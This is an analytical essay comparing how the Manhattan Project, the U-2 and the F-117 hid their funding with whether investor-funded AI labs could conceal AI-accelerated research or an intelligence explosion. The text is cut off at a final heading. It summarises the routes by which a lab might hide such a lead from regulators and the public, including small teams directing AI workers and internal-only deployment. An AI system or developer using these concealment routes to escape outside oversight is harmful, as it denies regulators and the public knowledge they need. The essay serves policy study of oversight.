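# Secret government programs and investor-funded AI labs: how the source of money limits concealment

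## What a secret program must hide, and from whom

The people who fund a secret technology program usually want to know what their money buys. But the US Congress paid for the atomic bomb and the F-117 stealth aircraft while most of its members knew little or nothing about them. Most leading AI companies, by contrast, have to persuade shareholders and lenders to fund them, customers to buy their products, and staff to work for them. Many AI researchers expect AI systems to take over part of AI research. A company where that had happened could pull ahead of its rivals, and of the governments meant to oversee it, before outsiders noticed. Does needing investors make that kind of secrecy harder?

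### The terms

An appropriation is money that a legislature votes for a government purpose. The US Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without one, and Congress takes up the regular appropriation acts every year, according to *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), published by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The glossary describes an appropriation account, the basic unit of such an act, as typically covering several activities or projects. A public vote on the account therefore need not reveal everything it pays for.

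A black program is a government program whose existence or purpose the government does not officially acknowledge, and whose budget it disguises. The formal US category is the unacknowledged special access program. Special access rules add to ordinary classification and, under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), apply when the threat to particular information is exceptional and the normal safeguards fall short. An earlier version, *Special Access Program (SAP) Policy* (2010), defines three grades. The department admits that an acknowledged program exists but classifies its details. The existence of an unacknowledged program is itself secret. A waived program is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from the usual reports to Congress.

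An investor-funded lab is an AI developer that depends on outside shareholders or lenders for much of its money, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Google DeepMind fits this definition less well because it belongs to a large, profitable company. Some interviewees in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) thought that labs owned by such companies have more freedom to keep capabilities to themselves.

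Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not outsiders can also use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only systems available solely inside the organization that built them. One example is the coding assistant trained on Google's proprietary data that AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can buy it too. The wider definition suits questions about research speed, because a model on public sale can also speed up research inside the lab that made it.

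Acceleration means faster progress in AI capabilities because AI systems do part of the research and engineering. It ranges from engineers finishing their coding sooner to an intelligence explosion, which Field and colleagues defined for their interviewees as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process needs no human intervention. Most of the argument about secrecy concerns an intelligence explosion, though a lab could have reasons to hide much milder acceleration.

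### Four secrets and five audiences

A program can conceal that it exists, what it is for, what its technology can do, and how fast that technology is improving. It can easily hide some of these while revealing others. An acknowledged special access program, for example, discloses that it exists but still hides what its technology can do.

AI labs long ago stopped hiding that they exist and what they aim to build. OpenAI is a household name, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", as Kwon and Casper note. That leaves capability and pace. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* offers a guess that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Labs sometimes disclose capabilities before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that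 Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

A secret program may try to hide from the public, its funder, rivals, foreign intelligence services and regulators, and it can succeed with one while failing with another. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. AI Futures Project uses that contrast to argue that secrecy about advanced AI would mostly keep Americans uninformed, since the Chinese government would probably find out anyway.

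Regulators have difficulty learning about AI systems that a company uses only internally. A product on the market generates user reports, outside research and press coverage. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment generates no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company releases. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, does cover internal use and requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from it. But the summaries are confidential and exclude the underlying evaluation data, and the law provides no independent way to check them.

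Labs have reason to hide information from rivals because a firm can suffer when competitors learn what it has disclosed. Economists call this harm proprietary cost. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab revealed it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

An investor-funded lab may want to tell different audiences different things. Investors might pay more for a company whose research is speeding up, but the same news could spur rivals and alarm regulators. The lab can share that news with investors alone in a confidential briefing, but not in a public filing, which everyone can read.

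### Four questions to ask of any funder

How much a funder exposes about a program seems to depend on how many people the program must tell, whether secrecy rules bind them, how often the program must ask for more money, and whether the funder's decisions become public through a vote, a share price or a filing.

Congress is close to an ideal funder for keeping a waived program secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a special access program may not start until the defense committees of both houses have had 30 days' notice. When the Secretary of Defense waives the normal reporting, however, the details go only to the chair and the ranking minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) puts that at eight people. Under the 2010 directive, the committees' staff directors may also be told, so the real number is a little higher. Documents on waived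 programs stay in the Defense Department's custody, and contractors may not show special access material to anyone in Congress without the approval of the Pentagon office that manages such programs.

On the third question, a black program looks more exposed, because Congress generally appropriates money every year. But the legal requirement for an annual report listing each program's costs and milestones ended on December 31, 2021, according to a note in the U.S. Code. On the fourth question, the vote is public, but it covers an account that includes many other things.

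Investors look different from a secret program's government funders in every respect, at least on paper. A lab may pitch to a few funds or to the whole stock market. Confidentiality agreements can bind the funds, but these are contracts and don't carry the criminal penalties that protect classified information. The lab has to go back to investors whenever its cash runs low. Before it can sell shares to the public, it must file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where competitors and journalists can read it too.

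### Could a lab keep an intelligence explosion secret?

These differences are the basis for the claim tested here, that labs that need investors cannot hide as state programs did. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overrate the chance that labs will keep their best systems secret, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show growing revenue to do so. Financial pressure of this kind was the most common reason interviewees gave for expecting labs to release models that can do AI research, coming up in 10 of the 25 interviews.

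Even so, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use. In 12 interviews, people mentioned that releasing such a model would give a lab's competitors an advantage. In 10, they mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips that are serving customers aren't available for experiments. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 with a small, non-random sample (the researchers invited 182 people), so I would not rely on the proportions and find the reasons more useful.

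*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay from 2025, describes how a lab might keep an intelligence explosion secret, though it rates this as somewhat unlikely. The essay acknowledges that staff leak, foreign spies pry, data centers are visible from space, and labs must keep raising capital. Its main counterargument is that AI systems would be doing most of the work. Software cannot leave the building, and a company can record everything it does and erase its memory afterwards. A very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, so fewer people would need to know just as the work became most sensitive. If an employee raised the alarm, they might sound like they were overhyping AI.

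The essay treats $10 billion to $100 billion as a plausible cost and lists private projects of about that size, such as the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in current money) and the Gorgon gas project ($54 billion). These precedents give little support for secret funding, since the Channel Tunnel's investors knew what they were paying for. A better argument in the same essay is that a lab could keep selling weaker, cheaper models while reserving its best ones for research, so nobody would have to fund something without knowing what it was. Concealment would also be easier if the decisive period lasted only a few months, because it could fit between two rounds of fundraising.

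One reader objected in the comments that competition would reduce the value of any secret lead, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, and that the evidence so far counts against secrecy. AI Futures Project expects secrecy to be feasible unless training the most capable systems requires learning from millions of customer interactions, which a lab could hardly do in secret.

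The main doubt about the claim is that investors who see a capable product cannot tell from it how fast the next one is coming. This is a problem even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months, each one step better than the last, and AI then doubles the pace of its research from two steps a year to four. If the lab keeps to its old release schedule, after a year its internal models will be two steps further ahead of its products than before, even though every demonstration it gave to investors was genuine.

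### Why acceleration is harder to see than a weapon

An observer can see a bomb test or an aircraft in flight, but has to infer how much AI is speeding up research. That takes at least two observations of progress and an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI. Nobody observes that speed directly, even inside the lab. Looking at the buildings doesn't help much either, since a data center serving chatbots to the public looks much like one running AI systems that do research.

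Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, only partly fill the gap. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that it is unclear how directly benchmark gains turn into real-world productivity, and that most benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out tasks such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labor, and how much faster staff think they work. Outsiders can roughly estimate headcount and computing power from public sources, but most of the other information is in company records.

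Even a lab with all its own records can misjudge how much AI speeds up its progress. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic has reported that its staff experienced an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. But progress also depends on experiments that need scarce chips. If half the time in a project went on waiting for experiments to run, staff who worked four times as fast would finish the project only 1.6 times as fast. The gain would be larger with less waiting, and a lab may not know well how much of its time goes on waiting. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also says it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release.

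Labs talk about acceleration in public. In May 2026 Anthropic said it saw "early signs" of AI speeding up AI development, and its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). An investor could take this as a candid warning or as a sales pitch. Some of the more skeptical researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that because labs are beholden to investors, they have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. The need for money may therefore lead labs to make more claims about acceleration without making those claims easier to check.

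## How the Manhattan Project's money was hidden

The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. Until 1944, its managers used accounts that Congress had already funded for broader purposes instead of asking for new money. They told a few congressional leaders about the bomb only when those accounts could no longer cover the project's costs.

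Project leaders wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons. They feared the news would make Germany speed up its own work, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, and they wanted the bomb to come as a surprise. Congress put this secrecy at risk mainly because it debates spending in public.

### From $6,000 to $500 million

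The government's first outlay was $6,000, in February 1940. A small Uranium Committee had recommended that the government buy graphite and uranium oxide, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Government Funding*. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard needed these for experiments at Columbia University, where they hoped to produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The committee was part of the Bureau of Standards, a government physics laboratory that supported its work. Congress had created the bureau in 1901 but did not know about the committee (Pry, 2010, *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*).

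Research money then came through agencies under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who organized much of the country's wartime science. From the summer of 1941 he ran a larger one, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which had the power to take on large engineering projects, according to the Nuclear Museum. The office took over the uranium work that November.

President Franklin Roosevelt kept control of the decision to start production and of the large sums it would require. On October 9, 1941, he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to get his permission before producing anything (Atomic Archive, *Bush Reports to Roosevelt*). Roosevelt also indicated that he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

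In December 1941 Bush met Vice President Henry Wallace and Secretary of War Henry Stimson to decide the next steps. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* recounts that he estimated the engineering plans and pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars and said the Army should take over once full-scale construction began. According to *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, the president's budget director, Harold Smith, attended too, because the group was discussing funds. Smith therefore knew about the project roughly two years before the leaders of Congress did.

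The Army joined the project in 1942. Atomic Archive's *Enter the Army* reports that Bush arranged for about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget to go to the Army's construction branch, the Corps of Engineers, while his own office kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. On December 28, 1942, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants to make the uranium and plutonium for bombs. Bush's report to him had itemized $500 million, according to Atomic Archive's *No Turning Back*, but the final cost was more than four times that amount.

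### Why the existing accounts ran short

Roosevelt could approve the plants without a new vote because the War Department could start building them with money already in its broad and very large wartime accounts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, later wrote that its plans changed too fast for regular budgeting, so the department allotted it available funds "as required" (quoted in Pry).

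Most of the money before July 1945 came from two accounts. One funded the Corps of Engineers. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, supervised the other, "Expediting Production", whose title suggested faster output of munitions. The project loosely fitted both descriptions, since the Corps was building factories and towns, and the factories were meant to produce a weapon.

It is unclear whether this was legal. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who spent months tracing the money, described the practice as siphoning from pools technically meant for other things. But in Statecraft's 2024 interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she also said she did not know exactly how officials managed it.

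The practice worked while the project was small beside the rest of the war effort, but by 1944 the project was no longer small. Groves wrote that it had to ask for new funds for the fiscal year beginning in July 1944. Early in 1945, Patterson told a House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion, well over twice the sum Bush had itemized in 1942. Edmondson instead attributes the change to officials' belief that the United States was moving too slowly and that Germany might be ahead. The two explanations can both be true, because fear of Germany ruled out slowing down to save money, and building giant plants at full speed cost more than officials could quietly take from other budgets.

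### The briefings of 1944

Early in 1944 Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. Stimson told them what the project had spent, what it would still need and approximately when it would be finished. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the plans for the war, and Bush described the science and what the weapon could do.

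These three legislators thus learned nearly everything the project was hiding from the rest of Congress. According to Groves, they approved without reservation and said the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

They also agreed that the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the bill it had put the money, and that Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall, and that nobody should question those items. Everyone else would hear only the most general reasons for the special treatment.

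A second meeting brought in four senators: Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Edmondson read Stimson's diary, in which Stimson regretted that Marshall could not come to this meeting. Pry writes that Marshall briefed all seven legislators, but the diary is better evidence because Stimson kept it at the time.

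The officials took care to leave few traces. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before that day. Rayburn had never heard of Bush. The legislators could not judge the physics, so they must have relied heavily on who was asking.

Congress then voted $800 million for the bomb in the 1944 military spending bill, under the line "expediting production". This was a little over a third of the project's total funding. The accompanying hearing report had a vague paragraph about supplying modern equipment to the armed forces. Edmondson searched the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who had questioned the line. One senator objected to a different provision, which he considered unrelated to military spending. In the hearings,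 members had argued about things like the training of air cadets. Edmondson told Statecraft that if she had been a reporter in 1944, she would have read past the line too.

### Seven legislators or eight

The introduction to Edmondson's interview lists eight legislators as knowing the secret. Edmondson herself said "seven or eight", but she also spoke of the seven members who had been at the briefings. Seven is better supported, because Pry names all seven and they match the two meetings, with three from the House and four from the Senate. Neither source names an eighth. The higher count may be imprecise, or it may include someone on the Appropriations Committee whom the House leaders had asked to keep quiet.

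In The Washington Times's (2016) version of a well-known story, Roosevelt asks Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee to hide a billion dollars for a secret plant. McKellar agrees and asks where in Tennessee it will go. The story does not fit the chronology, because the project had already moved its headquarters to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, by August 1943, before it needed any new money from Congress.

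Both counts include only the people officials had told about the bomb. Many more legislators knew that the War Department was spending heavily on something secret, as Patterson explained to Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (February 25, 1945). He and Marshall had testified about the project behind closed doors and had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in general terms, that it was the reason for the large requests under the two accounts.

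In 1947, Senator Millard Tydings recalled one such session. He said that Marshall asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and asked it not to inquire what the money was for, and that the committee wondered whether a billion would be enough. Tydings was giving only the gist, and the story sounds like one he had told before. But it agrees with Patterson's memorandum that committee members knew there was a secret and voted for the money anyway.

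### Members who asked anyway

The most dangerous inquiry came from Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee investigating waste in defense spending. Truman grew suspicious of the appropriations about two years before he became president. Stimson asked him to take the matter on trust, and Truman agreed to leave it until after the war. At some point his committee also resolved to visit the plant at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused, and Stimson had to write to the committee about it. Even as vice president, Truman did not learn what he had been asking about until after Roosevelt died in April 1945.

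Stimson could stop Truman with a personal appeal, but Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee on military appropriations, was more stubborn. Engel often turned up at military sites, at his own expense, to look for waste, and he noticed Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. Patterson talked him out of a visit early in 1944, but Engel raised the matter again a year later.

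By then the "Expediting Production" account was short of money again. In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee, which handled requests for extra money during the year, to let him move funds into the account from other War Department accounts. He said in closed session that the bomb project needed the money, and he declined to answer several questions. The subcommittee raised no objection. But Engel was very angry when he heard that Patterson had refused to answer, and he wrote to Stimson. Patterson thought Engel had been indiscreet even to dictate such a letter to a stenographer.

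On February 24, Patterson and Groves met Engel in the office of Congressman John Taber, along with Taber's colleague Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson said that he did not know what the project was. Instead, he named those behind it, including Bush and some of the country's most capable industrial companies. Engel replied that his job was to find out what public money was paying for, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report that Wednesday, so Patterson had until Tuesday night to decide what to show Engel.

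Taber and Wigglesworth suggested that Patterson give Engel a rough breakdown of the cost of land, roads, housing and industrial buildings. Much of the talk in Congress was about waste, and the breakdown would address that concern without revealing what the buildings were for. Patterson recommended the idea to Stimson, along with a visit to the two main sites by two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion and reliability", whom the congressional leaders would choose.

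Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge with a few colleagues, after Roosevelt and later Truman had approved the trip. Groves claimed the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money. Edmondson advises some caution about Groves's recollections, and she found no record of what Engel thought.

Patterson told Stimson that members of Congress had heard a good deal about the project from their constituents. It employed 120,000 people, had trouble finding enough workers, and was mysterious enough to attract gossip. Rumors of waste and expensive housing had reached Washington. This talk added to the pressure on Patterson, who saw "growing restlessness and impatience" among members who could learn nothing officially.

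Rayburn told a historian that he once saw one of the seven legislators talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about the project, and the reporter did not. This is Rayburn's own story, and it flatters him. If it is true, one of the very few legislators who had promised to keep the secret told a reporter, and it stayed out of print because the reporter cooperated at a time when the government was also censoring the press.

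### What the project kept secret

The plants were too large to hide. At Oak Ridge the government took thousands of acres of farmland, gave more than a thousand residents three weeks to leave, and built a town that grew to 75,000 people. The neighbors, the workers and, in time, much of Congress knew that something enormous was there, but most of them did not know its purpose. Groves divided the work so that each group saw only its own technical problem, and the Army told workers not to discuss their jobs even with their families.

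The secrecy was imperfect. The project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Army investigators attributed most of the leaks they uncovered to carelessness or ignorance. Soviet spies did far more harm, and the way Congress funded the project had little to do with that. Keeping legislators uninformed removed one way the enemy might have learned about the bomb, but the spies used others.

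The funding arrangement favored secrecy because the project had to tell only seven legislators the whole story. These leaders agreed to keep quiet, and the accounts of the briefings mention no oath or threat of prosecution. They could then vouch for the project to hundreds of colleagues, who voted without learning what the money was for. A company raising money from a few large funds might be able to conceal a project in a similar way if smaller investors were content to follow those funds.

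The secret was most at risk when the War Department had to ask Congress for more money. While the department could draw on existing accounts, members of Congress had no obvious occasion to demand an explanation. The new request led to a debate on the House floor, which Engel could use as a deadline. His threat was serious because a single member speaking in that debate could have drawn attention to the project. The eventual vote was public, but its wording was so dull that it revealed nothing about the project.

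The cost breakdown that Patterson proposed for Engel would have shown him what the project cost and how much of that was spent on roads, but not what the plants were meant to make or how close they were to making it. Similarly, an AI lab's accounts may show an investor how much the company spends on computing, but not how much faster its research has become.

The war made members of Congress unusually willing to accept secret funding. Pry argues that after Pearl Harbor they put the national interest first in a way that might be impossible in today's more partisan politics. Bush wrote in 1949 that Congress had put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. Marshall's reputation also helped. Rayburn later ranked him above Eisenhower as a potential president.

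Congress might still be able to keep such a secret today. People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that someone would rush to the cameras, but Edmondson thinks members tend to become more discreet when they reach senior posts on sensitive committees. Since the 1944 scheme depended on only seven people, the discretion of senior members probably matters more than that of Congress as a whole.

### If the bomb had failed

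The officials had only postponed Congress's questions. Truman had agreed to wait until the war was over, and Engel was threatening an investigation before it ended. Stimson's advisers also expected the arrangement to be temporary. During the war, Bush and James Conant, another of the project's scientific leaders, persuaded Stimson to set up a committee to recommend atomic legislation to the postwar Congress. Pry takes this as recognition that Congress would have to be told more and would take back its usual powers.

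If the July 1945 test in New Mexico had failed and the war had ended without a working bomb, the government would have spent about $2 billion without getting a weapon. It could not have denied the existence of its two vast complexes in Tennessee and Washington State. President Truman would have had good reason to remember what Stimson had asked of him. Congress would surely have investigated and asked Rayburn and the other leaders why they had told colleagues not to question the money. The purpose of the plants would probably have come out fairly soon, since secrecy would have been much harder to justify in peacetime.

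That prospect gave everyone involved a reason to keep records and avoid obvious waste, and it may be why Patterson was keen to let a few trusted legislators see the sites. But it gave Congress no say in whether to build the bomb. The government published its first official account of the project, the Smyth Report, on August 12, 1945, six days after the attack on Hiroshima.

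## How black programs were funded after the war, and the case of the F-117

In 1944 a few congressional leaders let the War Department hide the atomic bomb's funding in an ordinary spending bill, relying on little more than a promise of secrecy. After the war Congress gave secret spending a permanent legal basis. It first exempted the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from public accounting, and much later set rules for how the Pentagon reported its own black programs. By then the F-117 stealth aircraft had already been developed and entered service, and the public did not learn its price until the Air Force had bought nearly all of them.

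### Spending without vouchers

A government payment normally needs a voucher, a record that lets an auditor check what the money bought. The CIA Act of 1949 lets the agency's director spend money without that record for confidential, extraordinary or emergency purposes. The director signs a certificate for the amount, and the certificate counts as the voucher under the statute, as FindLaw prints it. The CIA's *Background of the Confidential Funds Authority of the Central Intelligence Agency* lists earlier uses of confidential funds, going back to the American Revolution.

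Another provision, in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3506*, lets other agencies transfer money to the CIA with the budget office's approval, despite the usual limits on moving funds between appropriations. Some of the money Congress votes under another department's heading can therefore end up at the CIA. The CIA has written permission to draw on other accounts, which the bomb's managers had done with uncertain legal authority.

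Congress controlled the CIA's total budget but had trouble using that control. According to CIA notes from 1953, the House Appropriations Committee cut the agency's operating budget by about 20% and left its reserve alone. Agency officials had the impression that Congressman John Taber, whose office had hosted the 1945 argument over the bomb's costs, wanted cuts but did not know where to make them, given the nature of the organization. Legislators who cannot see the details can still cut a budget by a percentage, but they may cut useful work and leave the waste.

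The statute now requires the director to notify the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees of any "novel and significant" expenditure within 30 days after making it. The committees may therefore learn of a new project only after the money has been spent.

### The reserve that paid for the U-2

Late in 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a plan for an aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from too high for its fighters to reach. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, went to the Pentagon on December 3 to settle the arrangements with the Air Force. According to the CIA's *Developing the U-2*, much of the meeting was about how to divert jet engines from existing Air Force orders, because a separate engine contract might have revealed the project. When Bissell then asked who would pay for the airframes, nobody answered and everyone looked at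 him.

The CIA paid from its Contingency Reserve Fund, which its director could use for covert activities once the president and the budget director agreed. Eisenhower authorized $35 million that month. The agency offered the manufacturer, Lockheed, $22.5 million for the airframes and kept the rest for cameras and life-support equipment. Lockheed needed cash before signing the formal contract. *The Secret History of the U-2* (Richelson, 2013) recounts that Bissell wrote a check for $1.25 million and mailed it to the home of Lockheed's chief engineer, Kelly Johnson. The final price for 20 aircraft was just under $19 million.

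Unvouchered money also reduced the number of people who had to know about the aircraft. The CIA could skip competitive bidding, so it did not have to describe the aircraft to companies that would lose the contract. Lockheed could buy most of its supplies without public tenders. Johnson took 25 engineers off other Lockheed projects and could not tell their supervisors why.

CIA director Allen Dulles briefed four members of Congress on the U-2 in February 1956, about 14 months after funding began and well after the first aircraft had flown. An internal CIA history (1992) names them as Senators Leverett Saltonstall and Richard Russell and Representatives John Taber and Clarence Cannon. No one else in Congress was officially told for four years. The House Armed Services Committee got its first CIA briefing on the U-2 only after the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960.

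The Soviet military knew about the flights much earlier. Ben Rich, who later ran the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret development shop, recalled that Soviet radar followed the U-2 "all the way". So for most of those four years, Soviet radar operators knew more about the overflights than nearly every member of Congress. The secrecy still protected the cameras and photographs, and it spared both governments a public quarrel.

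The bomb project's managers had gone to the leaders of Congress because they were running out of money. Dulles didn't need money, and he seems to have told the four legislators out of prudence. When a program can run on reserves, its funders lose their best chance to ask questions, and the same is presumably true for investors in a company with enough cash for several years.

The CIA blacked out the dollar amounts when it first released its history of the program. It restored many of them only in 2013, almost 60 years after the aircraft's price was set.

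### A taxpayer asks for the accounts

The constitutional clause that requires an appropriation for all spending also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money from time to time. In 1967 a taxpayer named Richardson wrote to the Government Printing Office to ask for that account. The Treasury sent him its published statement of receipts and expenditures but provided nothing further on the CIA. Richardson sued, arguing that the statement was fraudulent and that the CIA's right to spend on its director's signature was unconstitutional.

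A federal appeals court allowed the case to go ahead, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *United States v. Richardson* (1974). The Court decided the case on standing, the rule that people who sue must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. Under an earlier decision, taxpayers could sue as taxpayers only if they challenged a use of Congress's taxing and spending power and pointed to a specific constitutional limit on it. The majority held that Richardson was instead challenging the CIA's bookkeeping rules. Richardson also complained that he could not follow what the government did or vote intelligently. The majority replied that all members of the public shared that grievance equally, so it gave no individual a right to sue.

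The appeals court had noticed a problem with this position, since a taxpayer cannot challenge an appropriation without knowing about it. The Supreme Court did not decide whether secret accounts are constitutional. It left the matter mostly to Congress, which had itself passed the CIA Act.

### Special access programs

The Pentagon built its own system for weapons, since the CIA's arrangements were designed for intelligence work. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) traces the Pentagon's system to an executive order that allowed special limits on access to some classified information, and to a 1972 defense regulation. Under the regulation, research should generally stay unclassified, with an exception for an unusually significant breakthrough that other nations did not know about and that would help American security.

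William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, insisted from 1977 that stealth met this test. Until then, some of the groundwork had been unclassified. The aircraft maker Northrop had studied how edges scatter radar waves, drawing on a theory that the Soviet engineer Pyotr Ufimtsev had published. The Soviet military had shown no interest in applying it to aircraft. So the Pentagon was hiding an application of published physics and the fact that it worked.

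Legal protection was weak at first. In June 1977 a Defense Department lawyer warned that the law covered deliberate espionage but not leaks. Contractors' employees were signing secrecy agreements under an executive order that, in Collier's reading, did not seem to apply to companies working inside the United States. For a time, then, stealth relied on agreements similar to the confidentiality agreements that AI companies use.

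Officials hid the money in two main ways. They could give a program a code name, as the Air Force did when it listed the F-117 as "Senior Trend" in classified budget documents. This hid the purpose but left the amount visible to readers with access. They could also merge the money into a larger account, which hid the amount as well. Most members of Congress voted on the totals. Time's *Keeping Programs in the Black* reported that only a few chosen committee members and a handful of staff could analyze the figures for black programs such as the stealth bomber, or even know what they were for.

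Congress first wrote a reporting law for these programs in December 1987, four years after the F-117 entered service. Under the U.S. Code, each annual report had to give a brief description of every program, its milestones, its cost to date, and cost estimates for the current year, the coming budget year and the four after that. For a new program, the Pentagon also had to explain why it was secret and identify any similar programs, presumably so that Congress would not pay twice for the same thing. The first report had to cover the sums requested over the previous five years.

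Only since October 1991 has a program had to wait 30 days after the committees hear of it before it can start. The Pentagon must also give the committees 14 days' notice before it reveals classified information about a program, unless the secretary finds exceptional circumstances. Collier describes the reporting requirements as still in law. The waiting period and the notice are, but the requirement for annual reports has lapsed.

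### Lockheed's $10 million

The CIA's secrecy nearly kept Lockheed out of the stealth business. The company had cut the radar reflections of its later spy planes about a hundredfold, but it could not advertise work it had done for the agency. In 1974 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, asked for proposals for a small stealthy fighter. The CIA had kept Lockheed's stealth work secret from DARPA, which did not invite the company to submit one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) reports that Johnson had to get a letter from the CIA before Lockheed could disclose even limited details.

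Lockheed's proposal relied on a computer program, Echo 1, that predicted how a shape would reflect radar. The program could calculate only in two dimensions, so the engineers designed an aircraft out of flat panels. When they put a model on a test range, an officer watching the radar screen saw nothing until a crow landed on the model.

The Pentagon offered $20 million for two demonstrators. Rich thought the job would cost $30 million and asked Lockheed's top executives for the rest. Lockheed was just emerging from an airliner project that had cost it billions, but in 1976 Rich and the company's president, Lawrence Kitchen, persuaded the board to put up the $10 million.

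A company with public shareholders thus paid about a third of the expected cost of the demonstrators. The board could approve a sum of that size in one meeting without issuing new shares or explaining the technology to the market. This is a modest counterexample to the idea that private funders force companies to reveal secrets, because the sum was small and the government was the obvious customer for anything that worked.

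From then on stealth was deeply secret. The Pentagon moved the program, now called Have Blue, from the research agency to an Air Force special projects office. Its two demonstrators were about 40% smaller than the later F-117 and began flying in 1977. Both eventually crashed, but the tests went well enough to convince the Air Force to build a full-sized aircraft.

The Air Force had started planning the F-117 before Have Blue flew. Pioneers of Stealth's *The Advent of Stealth* describes a $1.9 million design study in April 1977 and an $11.1 million one that October. These amounts were tiny by Pentagon standards, so the riskiest technical questions were largely settled before the program needed large sums.

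### Building and paying for the F-117

Lockheed received the contract for full-scale development on November 16, 1978. The F-117 first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983. Lockheed built five development aircraft and 59 for regular use, delivering the last in July 1990.

The F-117 program cost $6.56 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). Nearly $2 billion went to development, $4.27 billion to procurement and $295 million to military construction. The Air Force put the cost of one aircraft at $42.6 million, but this "flyaway" price leaves out development and much else. For all 59 aircraft, it comes to about $2.5 billion, or 38% of the program's cost. Dividing the full cost by 59 gives $111 million per aircraft. Both per-aircraft figures are legitimate, but a legislator who heard only the flyaway price would have badly underestimated what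 the program was costing.

Keeping the secret took a lot of work. The Skunk Works team grew from about 75 people to a few thousand, and some 500 suppliers also worked on the aircraft. Each new team member had to wait months for a security clearance, which Rich said held the program back. Lockheed put the uncleared workers in a shop known as "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed nothing secret.

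The Air Force based the F-117 at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada, and delivered each aircraft at night inside a large transport plane. Staff who lived near Las Vegas flew in every week on a chartered airliner, returned four days later, and could not tell their families where they had been. For years the pilots flew only in darkness, often starting an hour after sunset. After the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft, pilots could train by day, which the unit's commander called much easier, especially for a pilot's first flight.

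### What leaked, and when

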